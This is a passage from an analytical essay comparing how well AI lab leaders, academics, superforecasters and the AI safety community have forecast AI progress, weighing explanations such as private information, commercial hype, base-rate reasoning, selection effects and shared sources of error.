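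These forecasts are only partly comparable. The researchers' question covered only AI working without human help, while the panel's also counted substantial assistance. Hassabis was talking about his own company's project, and people remember his remark partly because events came so close to it. Still, if the solution is correct, the lab leader missed by months and the typical academic by almost three decades.

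### What company insiders know, and what they sell

If lab insiders forecast better because they know unreleased results, their advantage should be largest over the next few months and fade after that. If they exaggerate to attract customers and investors, their public claims should be too optimistic even in the short term, and employees who answer a survey should be less optimistic than their bosses.

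There is some evidence that some forecasters have private information. One participant in Tetlock's tournament skipped a question because they already knew GPT-4's unreleased score, and Hassabis knew what his mathematicians were working on. The panel's industry staff were not clearly more accurate than the others, or clearly biased in one direction. But this is a weak test, because only 20 of the 76 work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and most of the questions are about events years away, for which knowing about the next model is little help.

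Lab leaders' forecasts are bullish while those of industry staff are unremarkable, which fits the commercial explanation. Todd suggests reading a leader's "six months" as six to 18 months, and Amodei's forecast about code came true at Anthropic near the upper end of that range. But people who expect AI to advance quickly are also more likely to found AI companies, so leaders may believe what they say. AI Impacts also found that public statements give earlier dates than surveys of similar people, which suggests that some of the optimism comes from speaking in public rather than from having something to sell. To separate these explanations, we would need forecasts that lab leaders made privately, before they knew anyone would publish them.

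Suspicion of commercial motives can make outsiders' forecasts worse. Experts on the panel who thought AI was likely to solve a Millennium problem most often cited Hassabis's claim. Those who thought it unlikely generally didn't mention the claim, and a few dismissed it as corporate talk.

### Academic caution and base rates

Academics seem to have misjudged particular fields, especially language and mathematics, rather than underestimated AI everywhere. If they were cautious by temperament, they should have underestimated progress on nearly everything, and by more than industry staff did. Their mathematics forecasts fit that pattern well, but their 2016 forecasts do not. Alexander judged the 2016 forecasts "just right" overall, and the researchers had expected faster progress in games than occurred. The panel's computer scientists, just over half of whom are professors, did not differ clearly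 from industry staff.

Superforecasters often start from a base rate, which is how often or how fast similar things have happened before. This should make their forecasts too low when a technology speeds up and relatively accurate when one stalls. Both happened in Tetlock's tournament, where superforecasters missed by more than experts did on AI benchmarks and by less on clean energy. Their 8% forecast for driverless taxis fits the same pattern, but nobody will know until 2030 whether it was sensible.

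The explanation works less well for 2026, when superforecasters expected the 80% METR time horizon to reach eight hours in 2028, two years before the experts did, and their median date for AGI was three years earlier. They may have started using the recent, faster pace as their base rate. Or their 2022 forecasts may have been low mainly because they knew less about AI, which fits Steinhardt's suspicion that they had missed the Minerva result. Either way, an upward correction to superforecasters' AI forecasts based on their 2022 results would now be out of date.

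### Who joins the safety community

The safety community mostly hasn't overestimated what AI can do. Epoch AI found that the AI Digest survey's median forecasts for 2025 were close or too low on most benchmarks, and Christiano's and Yudkowsky's forecasts for the olympiad were both far too low. People who expect AI to become powerful soon have more reason to work on its risks, so the community should lean towards expecting fast progress, but these results don't fit the simplest version of that argument, which predicts overestimates.

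But selection may still have raised the community's forecasts. If everyone outside the community expects a score 20 points below the outcome, and selection adds 12 points to insiders' forecasts, the insiders will still be 8 points too low. They will look well calibrated as long as AI keeps beating general expectations, and too optimistic once it stops. Many of the AI experts in Tetlock's tournament probably came from the community, and the experts gave the olympiad result almost four times the probability that superforecasters did. Selection would produce that gap, but so would greater knowledge of AI.

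Selection effects are clearer in forecasts about other people, since the AI Digest respondents and *AI 2027* both overestimated how much public attention AI would get.

Members of the community also disagree with each other. Christiano's probability that an AI would win gold at the olympiad was half of Yudkowsky's and almost the same as the tournament experts'. Christiano was also more willing than Yudkowsky to say in advance how a loss would change his mind. He wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%.

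### Shared reading and shared errors

Labs, academics and forecasters read the same results and often one another's forecasts. Steinhardt, for example, raised his MATH forecast because the Metaculus crowd was more optimistic, and the panel's experts cited METR's measurements and lab leaders' statements in their explanations. If all four groups underestimated AI in 2025 because they had read the same sources, their agreement is much weaker evidence than four independent judgements would be.

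A survey can also lead all its respondents into the same error. The panel showed its members an estimate that people used generative AI in 2% of US work hours in late 2024. Murphy and colleagues later replaced that figure with 4.1%, after the economists who had produced it revised their estimate. Todd reports that most panelists expected about 4% by the end of 2025, and the outcome was 5.7%. They expected use to double from the figure they were shown, but the rise from 4.1% to 5.7% was only about 39%. If the figures are comparable, experts, superforecasters and the public all underestimated how much people used AI because of the same outdated number, and overestimated how fast its use would grow.

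Groups that share an error can still be compared. If a misleading source lowers every group's forecast by 10 points, the gaps between them stay the same. Copying is more harmful because it shrinks the gaps and hides what each group would have believed alone. By spring 2026, superforecasters and experts on the panel had almost identical views of AI's importance in 2040. On average, superforecasters gave a 34% chance to a "technology of the century" and 23% to a "technology of the millennium", and experts gave 35% and 24%, the Forecasting Research Institute reports. The groups may have reached the same conclusion from the same evidence, or one may have moved towards the other. Researchers can't tell which happened unless they also ask panel members whose forecasts they had seen before answering.
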